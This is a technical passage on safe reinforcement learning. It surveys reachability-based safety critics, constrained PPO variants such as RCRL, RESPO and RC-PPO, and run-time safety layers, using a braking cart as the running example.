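The improvement over the one-step method is large, and most of it seems to come from looking further ahead, because the same method with $\lambda = 0$, which looks only one step ahead, did about as badly in simulation as the discounted version. In one-step learning, information about a fall moves back only one step per update, so 2,000 updates may have been too few.

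The supervised critic missed fewer lost states than λ-Reachability in every row. Chen and colleagues consider it an unrealistic ideal because it needs trajectories that run to a clear end. A simulator can often supply those, so for a fixed policy, plain regression on the observed worst margin is an obvious first method to try.

On the real robot, λ-Reachability wrongly classified 20% to 31% of the lost states as safe. A shorter look-ahead ($\lambda = 0.5$) reduced this error slightly on flat ground, to 18.8%. Chen and colleagues suggest that noisy sensors make long predictions learned in simulation less reliable.

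All these critics estimate $V^\pi$ for the recorded policy, so they identify the states from which this policy can avoid the hazard, which may be far fewer than the recoverable ones. The partly trained cart policy never brakes harder than 1 m/s², so even a perfect critic for it would put the boundary at 8 metres instead of 4.

### A discount that keeps the sign

El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, keep the discount but apply it differently. For avoiding a hazard, in discrete time, their equation amounts to

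$$W(s) = \max\left\{h(s),\ \gamma \min_a W(s')\right\},$$

and its solution is the worst *discounted* margin, $\gamma^t h(s_t)$, on the best trajectory. Multiplying a margin by a positive number never changes its sign, so a future violation keeps the value above zero however far away it is. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the ±1 example gives:

| State | True value | Discount of Fisac and colleagues | Sign-preserving discount |
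|---|---|---|---|
| Violation in 10 steps | +1 | +0.81 | +0.90 |
| Violation in 69 steps | +1 | just below 0 | +0.50 |
| Violation in 200 steps | +1 | −0.73 | +0.13 |
| Violation in 500 steps | +1 | −0.99 | +0.007 |
| No violation ever | −1 | −1 | 0 |

El-Hajj and colleagues prove that the update is a contraction with a single solution, which also satisfies a Hamilton–Jacobi variational inequality with a discount term. They show that a version with finite time steps and a finite set of actions converges to this solution as both become finer. The proofs assume deterministic dynamics that vary smoothly enough with the state, a bounded margin and no disturbance.

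The last row of the table shows a practical weakness. Over an infinite horizon, the discounted margin of a trajectory that stays safe shrinks towards zero, so every recoverable state has a value of exactly 0, whatever its safety margin. Although the equation is exact, a network with errors of 0.01 can't reliably distinguish these states from lost states that are 459 or more steps from a violation.

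El-Hajj and colleagues trained networks on two small systems with known dynamics and compared the results with conventional solvers. The first was a *double integrator*, a point that accelerates along a line, much like the cart, and had to reach a target. The point can get there from anywhere, so the network had no boundary to learn. The second was a Dubins car, which drives at constant speed, can only steer, and had to avoid a circular region. For the car, the learned boundary matched the reference well. Both systems have at most three state dimensions, which a grid handles easily. El-Hajj and colleagues leave open whether training a neural network converges to the right solution.

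In 2024, Li and colleagues proved that a single Bellman equation can both be a contraction and give the correct set. Their proof covers the task of reaching a target while avoiding a hazard, in discrete time and with disturbances. They also tested their method on racing drones with a 12-dimensional model. El-Hajj and colleagues therefore overstate the gap when they write that earlier work had achieved only one or the other, but they do add the exact link to the continuous-time theory.

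### Contraction without a discount

Other work from 2026 removes the discount altogether by using a finite horizon. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Contract2Reach*, cut time into slices, train one network per slice and work backwards from the last. With this report's sign for $h$, the value at time $t$ solves

$$V_t(s) = \max\left\{h(s),\ (1-\beta)\,V_{t+1}(s) + \beta \min_a V_t(s')\right\}.$$

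$V_{t+1}$ is the already trained, fixed network for the next slice. Only the second term contains the unknown network, so the update is a contraction with factor $\beta$. This factor depends only on the two step sizes and is 0.5 when they are equal. Lee and colleagues prove that the exact solution converges to the undiscounted safety value as both step sizes go to zero. They tested the method on systems with up to 40 dimensions and found it competitive with networks trained directly on the Hamilton–Jacobi equation and less sensitive to the learning rate.

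*Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) also avoids discounting by gradually lengthening the horizon up to a limit. It adds that a discount can still help in practice when the agent has a target to reach, because it gives a denser training signal and rewards early arrival. *Formalizing the Relationship between Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces the worst margin with a running cost summed along the trajectory, as rewards are in ordinary reinforcement learning, and proves that the sign of the total still identifies the backward reachable tube.

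A computation over a finite horizon only shows that the agent can stay safe until the horizon ends. A 2-second horizon is enough for the cart at 4 m/s, since it can stop in that time. At 6 m/s it needs 3 seconds to stop, so a 2-second horizon would put the computed boundary at 8 metres instead of 9.

### What a learned set does not certify

All the convergence proofs above assume exact updates, but a network fits its targets only approximately, at the states in its training data. Lee and colleagues quote a standard bound on how such errors build up: if each update is off by at most $\epsilon$ and the choice of action is perfect, the value of the resulting policy can be off by up to $2\beta\epsilon/(1-\beta)^2$, where $\beta$ is the contraction factor. With $\beta = 0.99$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, the bound is 198, which is too large to be useful for a margin that lies between −1 and 1. With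 $\beta = 0.5$ and the same $\epsilon$, it is 0.04, although in *Contract2Reach* errors can also pass from one slice to the next.

Jang and Xiao (2026) point out in *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows* that the error can go in either direction, so a rare arrangement of obstacles can make states that can no longer be saved look safe, without any warning. They train their network to make the safe set as large as possible without violating the Hamilton–Jacobi inequality, and search for counterexamples during training, so that any remaining error should be on the cautious side. They report almost no collisions in their tests, but failing to find a counterexample does not prove that none exists.

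Average accuracy is a poor measure because the errors that matter lie near the boundary. For the cart, an error in the value translates directly into an error in distance. A critic that is 0.3 too low at 4 m/s accepts states as close as 3.7 metres, even if it is right about 99% of all states. Lee and colleagues also found errors at the boundary that measures based on the set's volume can miss.

A buffer such as $\hat V \le -0.5$, where $\hat V$ is the learned value, helps only if a separate verification step has shown that the error is below 0.5. Even a perfect value is correct only for the dynamics used to compute it, so it becomes too optimistic as the brakes wear. A recoverable state is safe only if the agent then takes the right actions, and the policy trained by PPO may not take them.

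## Building reachability into PPO's objective

A PPO policy will reliably take the actions that keep the cart recoverable only if its training objective favours them. In 2022, Yu and colleagues added the safety value to that objective in a method called reachability constrained reinforcement learning (RCRL). Earlier work combining reachability with reinforcement learning had trained policies only to be as safe as possible, and a cart with such a policy would brake whenever it moved and never reach the loading mark. RCRL also trains the policy to seek reward wherever the state is still recoverable.

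Let $V_r^\pi(s)$ be the reward that policy $\pi$ can expect from state $s$, $V_h^\pi(s)$ its safety value, and $\mathcal{R}$ the recoverable set. With starting states drawn from a distribution $d_0$, RCRL solves

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_0}\Big[V_r^\pi(s)\,\mathbb{1}[s\in\mathcal{R}] - V_h^\pi(s)\,\mathbb{1}[s\notin\mathcal{R}]\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_h^\pi(s)\le 0 \ \text{ for all starting states } s \in \mathcal{R}.$$

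From a recoverable start, the policy must stay safe forever and maximise reward within that limit. From a lost start, no policy can satisfy the constraint, so the policy must minimise the worst violation, regardless of reward. For a cart 3 metres from the wall and approaching it at 4 m/s, that means full braking. If the simulator lets the cart roll on into the wall, full braking limits the overshoot to 1 metre.

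The constraint applies only to states in which an episode can start. Yu and colleagues prove that a policy satisfying it can stay safe from every recoverable state, provided the starting states cover the whole recoverable set. If the cart always starts at rest 20 metres from the wall, the constraint does not cover the state 4 metres from the wall at 4 m/s. In their quadcopter experiment, they started episodes at random positions and speeds, including some outside the permitted heights.

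### A price for every state

The formula contains $\mathcal{R}$, which nobody knows before training. RCRL avoids the problem by giving every state its own Lagrange multiplier $\lambda(s)$. A neural network computes it from the state, an idea from a 2021 method called feasible actor-critic (FAC), which constrained expected cost instead of the safety value. Training then looks for a solution of

$$\max_\pi\ \min_{0\le\lambda(s)\le\lambda_{\max}}\ \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_0}\Big[V_r^\pi(s) - \lambda(s)\,V_h^\pi(s)\Big].$$

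The multiplier rises in states where the safety value is positive and falls where it is negative. This separates the states without anyone having to label them:

| Cart at 4 m/s | Best possible safety value | Multiplier | What the policy learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 m from the wall | −2 | falls to zero | to collect reward |
| 4 m | 0 | settles at a finite value | to brake fully |
| 3 m | +1 | climbs to the cap | to minimise the overshoot |

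As the cap $\lambda_{\max}$ goes to infinity, the solution approaches that of the original problem.

A single multiplier for all states cannot prevent an action near a hazard without also discouraging it where it is safe. Coasting for one step at 4 m/s and then braking fully raises the cart's safety value by 0.4, whether the wall is 4 or 60 metres away. Suppose coasting also earns 0.2 more reward than braking. A multiplier above 0.5 then prevents the fatal coasting step at 4 metres, but applying it everywhere would also make the cart brake needlessly at 60 metres.

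### One iteration of the PPO version

Yu and colleagues call their PPO version reachability constrained optimization (RCO). Take the partly trained cart policy that never brakes harder than 1 m/s², at 6 metres and 4 m/s. One iteration goes as follows:

1. The current policy drives for 8,000 steps, in episodes of up to 1,000.
2. For each step, the software adds up the later rewards and records the worst margin in the rest of the episode. Here the cart overshoots by 2 metres, so the worst margin is +2.
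3. The two critics give the advantages $A_r$ for reward and $A_h$ for safety. One step of full braking would lower the safety value from 2 to 1.61, so its $A_h$ is −0.39. Coasting would raise it to 2.4, so its $A_h$ is +0.4.
4. The multiplier network computes $\lambda(s)$ for every state in the batch.
5. Both critics train on the results of step 2.
6. PPO updates the policy on $A_r - \lambda(s)A_h$, clipping the two terms separately. If full braking costs 0.2 units of reward, the update encourages it once $\lambda(s)$ is above about 0.51.
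7. The multiplier network raises $\lambda(s)$ in this state, because the safety value is positive.

Once the policy has learned to brake at 2 m/s², the safety value here is −2 and the multiplier sinks back towards zero.

RCO's published loss needs two corrections before it is implemented. The reward term lacks a minus sign, so minimising the loss as printed would teach the agent to avoid reward. The loss also trains the multiplier on safety advantages, which average zero over the policy's own actions and therefore cannot show whether a state is safe. The paper's general version has the right sign and uses the safety value itself, as in step 7.

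The critics must learn fastest, the policy more slowly, and the multiplier slowest. If the critics are too slow, they keep predicting an overshoot of 2 metres after the policy has learned to brake, and the multiplier keeps rising. If the multiplier is faster than the policy, it can reach the cap at 6 metres before the policy has learned full braking, and the objective then treats a recoverable state as unrecoverable.

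The published settings follow this rule only loosely. RCO uses a learning rate of 0.0003 for both the critics and the policy, and 0.0001 for the multiplier. The version for SAC separates the rates much more, starting at 0.0001 for the critics, 0.00002 for the policy and 0.0000006 for the multiplier.

### How well RCRL worked

Yu and colleagues first tested RCRL on a double integrator whose position and velocity had to stay between −5 and 5, with an acceleration of at most 0.5. A numerical solver can compute this system's recoverable set almost exactly, and the learned boundary closely matched the solver's. The check is useful but covers only two dimensions, and Yu and colleagues show the match in a plot without reporting a numerical error.

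For harder tasks, they compared RCRL with two ways of describing the safe states by formula:

- A *control barrier function* (CBF) limits how fast the margin may rise: $\dot h + \mu h \le 0$. For the cart, this means $v \le \mu x$.
- A *safety index* (SI) combines the margin with its rate of change, $\varphi = \sigma - (-h)^n + k\dot h$, and must fall whenever it is positive.

The CBF and the SI both need hand-set constants, which are easy to get wrong, as the cart shows. With $\mu = 0.1$ per second, the CBF requires 40 metres at 4 m/s, ten times the distance the cart needs. With $\mu = 1$, it requires the correct 4 metres at 4 m/s but accepts 6 metres at 6 m/s, where the cart needs 9. With the constants from the experiments ($\sigma = 0.1$, $n = 2$, $k = 1$), the SI would accept the cart at 2.02 metres and 4 m/s, when it is already certain to crash.

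In Safety Gym, wheeled and four-legged robots had to reach goals among obstacles, which they sensed with a simulated lidar. RCO had many violations early in training, but still the fewest of the methods tested, including PPO-Lagrangian. Its reward was comparable to or better than that of PPO-CBF and PPO-SI, which train PPO on the two formulas with a multiplier. Yu and colleagues published only training curves for this comparison, so the differences are hard to quantify.

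The quadcopter experiment shows more clearly how a better recoverable set improves performance. The quadcopter had to follow a circle of radius 1 while staying at heights between 0.5 and 1.5, although parts of the circle lie outside this band. The SAC version of RCRL stayed within the band and followed the circle closely wherever it could. The CBF version also had no violations, but it treated nearly all vertical movement as unsafe and only flew back and forth horizontally.

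### RESPO: learning the probability of a violation

RCRL assumes deterministic dynamics. If random gusts left no state recoverable, all its multipliers would climb to the cap and reward would no longer matter. Ganai, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe a method for random dynamics called RESPO. It trains a network $p(s)$ to estimate the probability that even the safest policy will enter the hazard:

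$$p(s) = \max\left\{\mathbb{1}[h(s)>0],\ \gamma\,p(s')\right\}.$$

The discount $\gamma$ lowers the estimate $p$ for violations that are still several steps away. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $p$ is about 0.87 for a cart that is certain to hit the wall in fourteen steps.

This estimate decides how much reward and safety count in each state. With $V_c^\pi$ as the expected discounted cost and a single multiplier $\lambda$, RESPO solves

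$$\max_\pi\ \min_{\lambda\ge 0}\ \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_0}\Big[(1-p(s))\left(V_r^\pi(s) - \lambda V_c^\pi(s)\right) - p(s)\,V_c^\pi(s)\Big].$$

Dividing by $1-p$ gives an effective penalty of $\lambda + p/(1-p)$ per unit of cost. If $\lambda$ is 2, the penalty is 2 where the cart is certainly recoverable ($p = 0$), 3 at $p = 0.5$, 11 at $p = 0.9$ and 101 at $p = 0.99$. RESPO therefore gets a state-dependent penalty from a probability, without a multiplier network.

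RESPO uses total cost instead of the worst violation because the worst violation gives the agent too little guidance once it is in the hazard. If a robot is half a metre inside a forbidden zone, its safety value is at least 0.5 whatever it does next. RCRL therefore rates leaving at once and staying there forever as equally good, whereas the total cost is lower if the robot leaves. Ganai and colleagues prove that for deterministic dynamics and a discount close enough to 1, the best policy under RESPO's objective returns to the recoverable set whenever it can.

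In a test on a double integrator that starts in a state where a violation is unavoidable, RESPO returned to the recoverable set and RCRL did not. However, the test used a cost of 0 or 1 as the margin, which gave RCRL no information about distance. A graded margin would at least have given RCRL an incentive to limit how far it went beyond the boundary.

For the main comparison, Ganai and colleagues trained PPO-based versions of RESPO and RCRL, along with several other methods, on six tasks, with 9 million steps and five seeds each:

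- On PointButton, where a robot presses buttons among moving obstacles, RCRL earned slightly more reward than RESPO but had over three times as many violations.
- On BallRun and DroneCircle, RESPO ended with almost no violations. DroneCircle had 5% random noise in its dynamics.
- On HalfCheetah, RESPO had no violations and the highest reward of the safe methods.
- PPO-Lagrangian earned the most reward on DroneCircle, at a much higher cost that was close to its budget.

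RCRL did far worse in these tests than in those of Yu and colleagues, getting either high reward with many violations or low reward with few. Part of the reason may be that Ganai and colleagues define the margin as zero everywhere outside the hazard, so a safety value based on it gives no credit for keeping a safe distance. Their results suggest that RESPO is the better choice when the only available signal is a cost, but they don't show which method is better when the actual distance to the hazard is available. CRAX, the large 2026 benchmark, included neither method.

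RESPO can also rank several constraints by giving each its own probability network. In one test, two drones had to pass through a narrow tunnel one at a time. Avoiding the walls came first, keeping 0.5 metres apart came second, and staying within 0.8 metres of each other for communication was a soft constraint. With RESPO, the drones never touched a wall and were less than 0.5 metres apart only briefly. They hit the wall with PPO-Lagrangian, RCRL and FAC, which treat all constraints alike.

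RESPO's multiplier can only increase, like any multiplier with a budget of zero. Each update raises it in proportion to $(1-p)V_c$, so states where $p$ is near 1 contribute little, and unavoidable violations don't drive it up. In an experiment that ran PPO-Lagrangian with a budget of zero and without $p$, the multiplier quickly grew so large that the agent earned almost no reward.

### RC-PPO: reaching a goal at the lowest cost

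Sometimes the task itself is to get somewhere, and the designer wants to do it cheaply. So, Ge and Fan (2024), in *Solving Minimum-Cost Reach Avoid using Reinforcement Learning*, train an agent to reach a goal region, avoid a hazard on the way and spend as little as possible, for instance on energy. The usual approach adds up a reward for arriving and penalties for the rest, and someone has to pick the weights. Their method, RC-PPO, has no such weights. It adds two variables to the state $x$:

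- $y$ is −1 until the agent enters the hazard and +1 from then on.
- $z$ is the remaining budget. It starts at $z_0$, and each step subtracts that step's cost.

If $g(x) \le 0$ inside the goal region, all three requirements fit into one number,

$$\hat g(x,y,z) = \max\{g(x),\ C y,\ -z\},$$

where $C$ is a positive constant. This number is at most 0 only if the agent is at the goal, has never entered the hazard and has not overspent. The value of a policy is the lowest $\hat g$ on its trajectory, and the cheapest solution is the smallest $z_0$ for which this value can still be at most 0.

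In the first phase of training, PPO trains a policy that observes $z$, with a random starting budget in each episode, so one network learns to act under both tight and generous budgets. In the second phase, RC-PPO fixes the policy to its most likely action in each state, fine-tunes the critic for that policy and searches for the smallest sufficient budget by bisection. If a cart needs a budget of between 0 and 64 units to reach the loading mark, six evaluations of the critic narrow the smallest sufficient budget down to within one unit. Sauté RL also puts the remaining budget in the state, but has the designer choose the budget.

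So and colleagues tested RC-PPO on six simulated tasks, including a pendulum, a walking robot and a quadcopter in wind. Its cumulative cost was up to 57% lower than that of existing methods that reached the goal about as often. In the pendulum task, RC-PPO swung the pendulum back and forth to build up energy, which takes longer but needs less effort. In the quadcopter task, it flew the quadcopter downwind first, which reached the goal sooner and at a lower cost.

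RC-PPO also outperformed ordinary PPO trained with a wide range of weights, beating every combination tested. For a simple example, the paper proves that no choice of weights gives the optimal solution. These results are good evidence that the advantage comes from RC-PPO's formulation of the problem rather than from poorly chosen weights in ordinary PPO.

RC-PPO has a serious flaw for an agent near a hazard, though, as So and colleagues acknowledge. Two policies that both fail to reach the goal can have the same value even if one of them is unsafe. The value depends only on the best moment of the trajectory, so a later crash does not make it worse. A cart without enough budget to reach the loading mark therefore gains nothing by avoiding the wall. The theory also requires deterministic dynamics, which rules out *domain randomisation*, the common practice of varying the simulator's physics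 so that a policy will work on a real robot.

### A steadier multiplier network

Multiplier networks often oscillate, and Zhang and colleagues identify several causes besides the usual lag. Raising the multiplier in one state also raises it in similar states, so safe areas next to a hazard are penalized too heavily. Once the policy avoids a dangerous state, the training data contain few examples of it, and the network can stop assigning a high multiplier there. Gradient ascent also updates the network's weights rather than the multiplier itself, so the multiplier may change by much more than intended. Suppose the multiplier is $w^2$ for a single weight $w$, the violation is 1 and the step size is 0.1. A direct update would raise the multiplier by 0.1, but at $w = 3$, gradient ascent on $w$ raises it from 9 to 12.96.

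Their 2026 framework, ALaM, first calculates what the multiplier should be and then trains the network to match it. For a state with expected cost $V_c(s)$, the target is

$$\lambda_{\text{target}}(s) = \max\left\{0,\ \lambda(s) + \rho\,V_c(s)\right\}.$$

Like PPO-EAL, ALaM adds a squared penalty to the policy's objective. The penalty's strength, $\rho$, rises by 1% whenever violations are too large, up to a maximum of 5.

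Zhang and colleagues combined ALaM with SAC and tested it on eight tasks from Safety Gymnasium, with 4 million steps and five seeds. The combination had the best overall balance of reward and cost. When they trained the same network by gradient ascent instead, it oscillated more and did worse on both measures. In a navigation task, ALaM's multiplier increased around obstacles as the robot went faster, as it should, because stopping distance grows with speed. An older multiplier network marked almost the whole area as dangerous at high speed.

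These results have two limitations. Zhang and colleagues relaxed the constraint to $V_c(s) \le 0.1$ to keep the policy from becoming too cautious. With a cost of 1 per unsafe step and $\gamma = 0.99$, a state can satisfy this constraint even if the agent is certain to take an unsafe step 230 steps later. P3O and CRPO also did poorly in the comparison, but they are on-policy methods, for which 4 million steps is very little training.

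Nobody seems to have tested ALaM's regression step in RCO, although it would be easy to add. Forgetting could be a bigger problem there, because PPO trains only on its latest batch. Storing old dangerous states for the multiplier and the safety critic might help.

### Diffusion policies

PPO usually draws its actions from a Gaussian, a bell curve around one preferred action. This works for the cart, whose safe actions form one continuous range. A car heading straight for an obstacle can safely steer left or right, but not in between. If steering values from −0.5 to 0.5 lead to a crash, a Gaussian centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1 produces one of them 38% of the time. Training can avoid this by shifting the Gaussian to one side, but that side may be the worse one.

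A *diffusion policy* starts from random noise and turns it into an action over several steps, so it can give high probability to both left and right and almost none to the middle. Li, Kim and Herbert (2026), in *Safe Score Matching*, train such a policy with a reward critic $Q_r$ and a safety critic $Q_h$, which predicts the worst margin after action $a$. The policy should match

$$\pi^*(a \mid s) \propto \begin{cases} \exp\left(\alpha\,Q_r(s,a)\right) \text{ if } Q_h(s,a)\le 0, \text{ otherwise } 0, & s \text{ recoverable},\\ \exp\left(-\beta\,Q_h(s,a)\right), & s \text{ lost.} \end{cases}$$

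The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how strongly the policy prefers the best actions. At 4.2 metres and 4 m/s, any braking of at least about 1 m/s² keeps the cart recoverable. The target policy gives weaker braking zero probability and favours higher-reward actions among the rest. The policy learns this target by following the gradient of $Q_r$ for actions that pass the safety check, or the gradient of $-Q_h$ if the state is unrecoverable.

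Compared with the PPO-based methods, Safe Score Matching can represent separate groups of safe actions, and it needs no multiplier that could lag or hit a cap. Li and colleagues tested it on two quadcopter tasks and an F-16 that had to stabilise itself while avoiding a hazard. Its task performance was the best or nearly the best in all three, and its safety critic rarely rated unsafe states as safe. The other reachability methods tended to be more cautious. On two speed-limit tasks, it had the lowest cost of all methods with competitive reward. In one demonstration, a quadcopter starting from almost the same position passed the obstacles sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right.

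The method is off-policy, so using it requires giving up PPO. It also depends even more directly on the safety critic, because an error in the critic immediately changes which actions the target permits. Li and colleagues make no guarantee for the trained policy and measure its safety by experiment. For a robot with one continuous range of safe actions, the added complexity is probably not worthwhile.

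### What the convergence theorems assume

Yu and colleagues and Ganai and colleagues both prove that their methods converge to a locally optimal policy. The proofs rest on these assumptions:

- The states and actions are finite in number, and the episodes, rewards and margins or costs are bounded.
- Some policy that the network can represent keeps the agent safe from every recoverable starting state.
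- The networks change smoothly with their weights.
- Each learning rate has an infinite sum over time, while the sum of its squares is finite. The ratio of each slower rate to the next faster one goes to zero.

Learning rates of $k^{-0.6}$ for the critics, $k^{-0.8}$ for the policy and $k^{-1}$ for the multiplier at update $k$ would satisfy the last condition. The multiplier's rate would then be 6% of the critics' after a thousand updates and 0.4% after a million. In RCO, the multiplier's rate starts at a third of the critics'. All the rates fall to zero by the end of training, so their sums are finite and the policy stops changing whether or not it has converged.

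The cart's position and speed are continuous, so the theorem doesn't cover even this small example. In a finite problem, a critic can store a separate value for every state, but a neural network shares its weights between states, so correcting the safety value at 3 metres can make it less accurate at 4. Ganai and colleagues also assume that training finds the best possible fit for the critics, which no practical training method ensures. Yu and colleagues treat the discounted safety value as the true one in their proof, although discounting makes it too optimistic.

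The theory also requires a very large cap on the multiplier. Ganai and colleagues derive how large the cap must be for safety always to outweigh reward. With rewards of at most 1, costs of 0 or 1, $\gamma = 0.99$ and episodes of 1,000 steps, it must be about 2.3 million, even without any randomness. Multipliers that large would make the reward negligible in every update.

ALaM's proof allows continuous states but assumes that reward is a concave function of the policy and cost a convex one, which rarely holds in reinforcement learning. It also assumes exact networks and a perfectly optimised policy in each round. The convergence proof by So and colleagues covers a version of RC-PPO without the advantage estimator that PPO uses. None of these theorems establishes how safe a particular network is after a finite amount of training.

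### How a wrong recoverable set shows up

If the learned set is too small, the agent becomes overly cautious or stops moving. Ganai and colleagues saw this with FAC, whose average multiplier grew to nine times RESPO's while its reward stayed very low. They also caused it in RESPO by changing $p$'s learning rate. Making the rate ten times faster or slower roughly halved the reward, and a factor of 100 brought it close to zero. When $p$ learns too fast, it describes the current policy instead of the safest one, so the partly trained cart would count as lost at 6 metres. When it learns too slowly, the multiplier explodes before $p$ has identified the violations that no policy could have prevented.

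A multiplier at its cap is normal in a lost state, so the average multiplier over all states can be misleading. Running a simple fallback, such as full braking, from a few hundred states in the simulator is more informative. If the fallback keeps the cart out of the wall, the state is certainly recoverable, and by the end of training its multiplier should be well below the cap and its $p$ close to zero. If many such states still have multipliers at the cap, the multiplier is probably being updated too fast or spreading penalties from lost states to their neighbours.

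The critic can also make the opposite error and accept states from which the agent cannot stop. Training then looks successful at first because reward is high and the multipliers are low, but violations continue. Starting the current policy from states just inside the learned boundary and counting the crashes can reveal this error. The cart at 3.8 metres and 4 m/s is a good test, since a critic trained with $\gamma = 0.99$ will probably rate it as safe. Possible remedies include a higher discount, training targets that look further ahead, and more episodes that start near the boundary. A larger multiplier won't help, because the critic predicts no violation in these states for it to penalise.

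## Checking each action before it is executed

Even a well-trained policy sometimes samples a bad action. A safety layer guards against this by checking every action at run time:

1. The policy proposes an action.
2. A monitor predicts where the action leads, and whether the system could still avoid the hazard from there.
3. If it could, the layer passes the action on unchanged. If not, the layer executes a different action that passes the check.

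Suppose the cart is 4.5 metres from the wall and moving towards it at 4 m/s, so full braking would stop it half a metre short of the wall. If the policy proposes accelerating at 2 m/s², the cart would be 4.09 metres from the wall at 4.2 m/s one step later and would need 4.41 metres to stop, so the layer rejects the action. Coasting would leave the cart 4.1 metres from the wall with a stopping distance of 4 metres, so the layer allows it.

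If the cart starts in a recoverable state and every executed action leads to another recoverable state, the cart can never hit the wall, whatever policy it uses.

The alternative to checking each action is to verify the policy itself. Krasowski (2024), in *Guaranteeing Complex Safety Specifications for Autonomous Vehicles via Reinforcement Learning*, explains that this rarely works for vehicles because it requires checking the policy in every traffic situation that could occur, and again after every training update. A safety layer only has to check the vehicle's current situation.

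### Predicting where an action leads

The simplest monitor looks up a stored safety value for the next state. In the example, the value is +0.32 after accelerating and −0.1 after coasting. If the stored value is exact, the layer intervenes only when it must, so it is as permissive as possible. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) found that training with a sufficiently permissive layer need not lower final performance. But for larger systems, the stored value usually comes from a neural network, which can wrongly accept states from which failure is unavoidable.

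Another monitor simulates the proposed action followed by a fallback controller, such as full braking, until the system is at rest. If the proposed action is to coast, the simulation takes 21 steps and ends 0.1 metres from the wall. This monitor needs a simulator but no stored value. How permissive it is depends on the fallback. If the fallback braked at only 1 m/s², the layer would intervene much too early.

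A single simulation covers only one possible future. A set-based monitor encloses every state consistent with the sensor readings and the assumed disturbances, as described earlier for braking plans. If the cart's sensors can be off by 5 centimetres and 0.05 m/s, then in the worst case the cart is 4.045 metres from the wall after coasting and moving at 4.05 m/s, so it needs 4.10 metres to stop. The set-based monitor therefore rejects coasting, although both of the other monitors accept it.

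In *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Thumm, Pelat and Althoff (2023) use set-based prediction to calculate everywhere that people or obstacles could be as the robot moves. Their monitor checks one short step of the intended motion, followed by a complete emergency stop, against these predictions. If the check fails, the robot falls back on the emergency stop that passed the check one step earlier, so it always has a verified plan.

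The layer runs this check several times during each of the policy's actions, which makes it less restrictive. If the cart's layer checked only every 0.5 s, it would have to reject coasting at 4 m/s within 6 metres of the wall. With a check every 0.1 s, it can allow coasting until the cart is 4.4 metres from the wall.

The method requires a state in which the robot can stay safe indefinitely, and standing still usually qualifies. In one task, standing still did not qualify because a button could change from permitted to forbidden the moment the robot touched it, so the layer could not include the rule about wrong buttons.

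### Replacement, projection and masking

Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, sort safety layers by what they do about unsafe actions:

- *Replacement* swaps the unsafe action for a safe one that need not resemble it. This can be the fallback controller's action or a random draw from the safe actions.
- *Projection* executes the safe action closest to the proposal.
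- *Masking* removes the unsafe actions before the policy chooses.

At 4.5 metres and 4 m/s, the cart can safely use any acceleration from −2 to about 0.48 m/s². If the policy proposes 2, projection executes 0.48, while replacement with the fallback brakes fully. The two corrections leave the cart in quite different positions:

| Correction | Executed acceleration | One step later | Allowed in that state |
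|---|---|---|---|
| Projection | 0.48 m/s² | 4.10 m, 4.05 m/s | only almost full braking |
| Replacement by the fallback | −2 m/s² | 4.11 m, 3.80 m/s | −2 to 0.61 m/s² |

Projection changes the policy's proposed action least at the current step, but it uses up the whole safety margin at once. In experiments by Krasowski and colleagues, a few unsafe proposals in a row quickly left very few safe actions. They suggest projecting to a point inside the safe range instead of onto its edge. They also cite an argument from earlier reachability research that the safest available action works better than projection when the real environment is uncertain, but an action very different from the proposal may keep the agent from finishing its task.

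The corrections also change how often the agent tries each action. If an untrained policy spreads its proposals evenly between −2 and 2 m/s², 38% of them are unsafe in this state. Projection changes each unsafe proposal to 0.48 m/s², while replacement by the fallback changes it to full braking. Random replacement spreads the unsafe proposals evenly over the safe range, which encourages exploration but makes it harder for the agent to exploit what it has learned.

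Masking is easy when there are few actions. If the policy would accelerate with probability 0.6, coast with 0.3 and brake with 0.1, masking an unsafe acceleration sets its probability to zero and scales up the others, to 0.75 for coasting and 0.25 for braking. For continuous actions, Krasowski and colleagues rescale the full range of actions to fit the safe range. On the cart, a proposal of 2 would become 0.48 and a proposal of 0 would become −0.76. But their method requires both ranges to have the same centre, which would restrict the cart to between −0.48 and 0.48 and rule out hard braking just before the cart needs it. They acknowledge that no efficient, general method exists for continuous masking.

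### Projection with polynomial zonotopes

Finding the nearest safe action takes some work when the dynamics are nonlinear and the obstacles move. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning via Action Projection using Reachability Analysis* (Kochdumper, Krasowski and colleagues, 2022) computes the reachable set for all actions at once and tracks which action leads to which part.

The cart shows the idea. Write the acceleration as $a = 2\alpha$, with $\alpha$ between −1 and 1. If the cart starts at 4.5 metres and 4 m/s, accelerates at $a$ for one step and then brakes fully, it stops at a distance of

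$$0.1 - 0.41\,\alpha - 0.01\,\alpha^2$$

metres from the wall. An ordinary zonotope can only contain linear terms, but a *polynomial zonotope* also allows powers and products such as $\alpha^2$. Uncertainties get factors of their own. A position error of up to 5 centimetres adds $0.05\,\beta$, with $\beta$ between −1 and 1, and the action has to be safe for every $\beta$. This leaves the condition $0.05 - 0.41\,\alpha - 0.01\,\alpha^2 \ge 0$, so $\alpha$ can be at most 0.12 and the acceleration at most 0.24 m/s². The layer then picks the permitted $\alpha$ closest to the proposal.

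Obstacles with several sides make the calculation harder. A car avoids a rectangle if it stays beyond at least one of the four sides, and choosing the side requires a solver that handles yes-or-no variables. Kochdumper and colleagues speed this up by using linear approximations, merging similar constraints and computing reachable sets in advance. These shortcuts make the layer somewhat more cautious.

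The layer was tested on agents trained with PPO. In 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios, an agent trained without the layer collided 10 times and reached its goal in 95.35%. With the layer added, it had no collisions and reached the goal in 96.25%. Solving the projection took 0.043 s on average. On a real model racing car, the projection took 0.14 s, and the car avoided an obstacle that it hit without the layer. On a simulated quadrotor with a convex safe region, the projection took 0.004 s.

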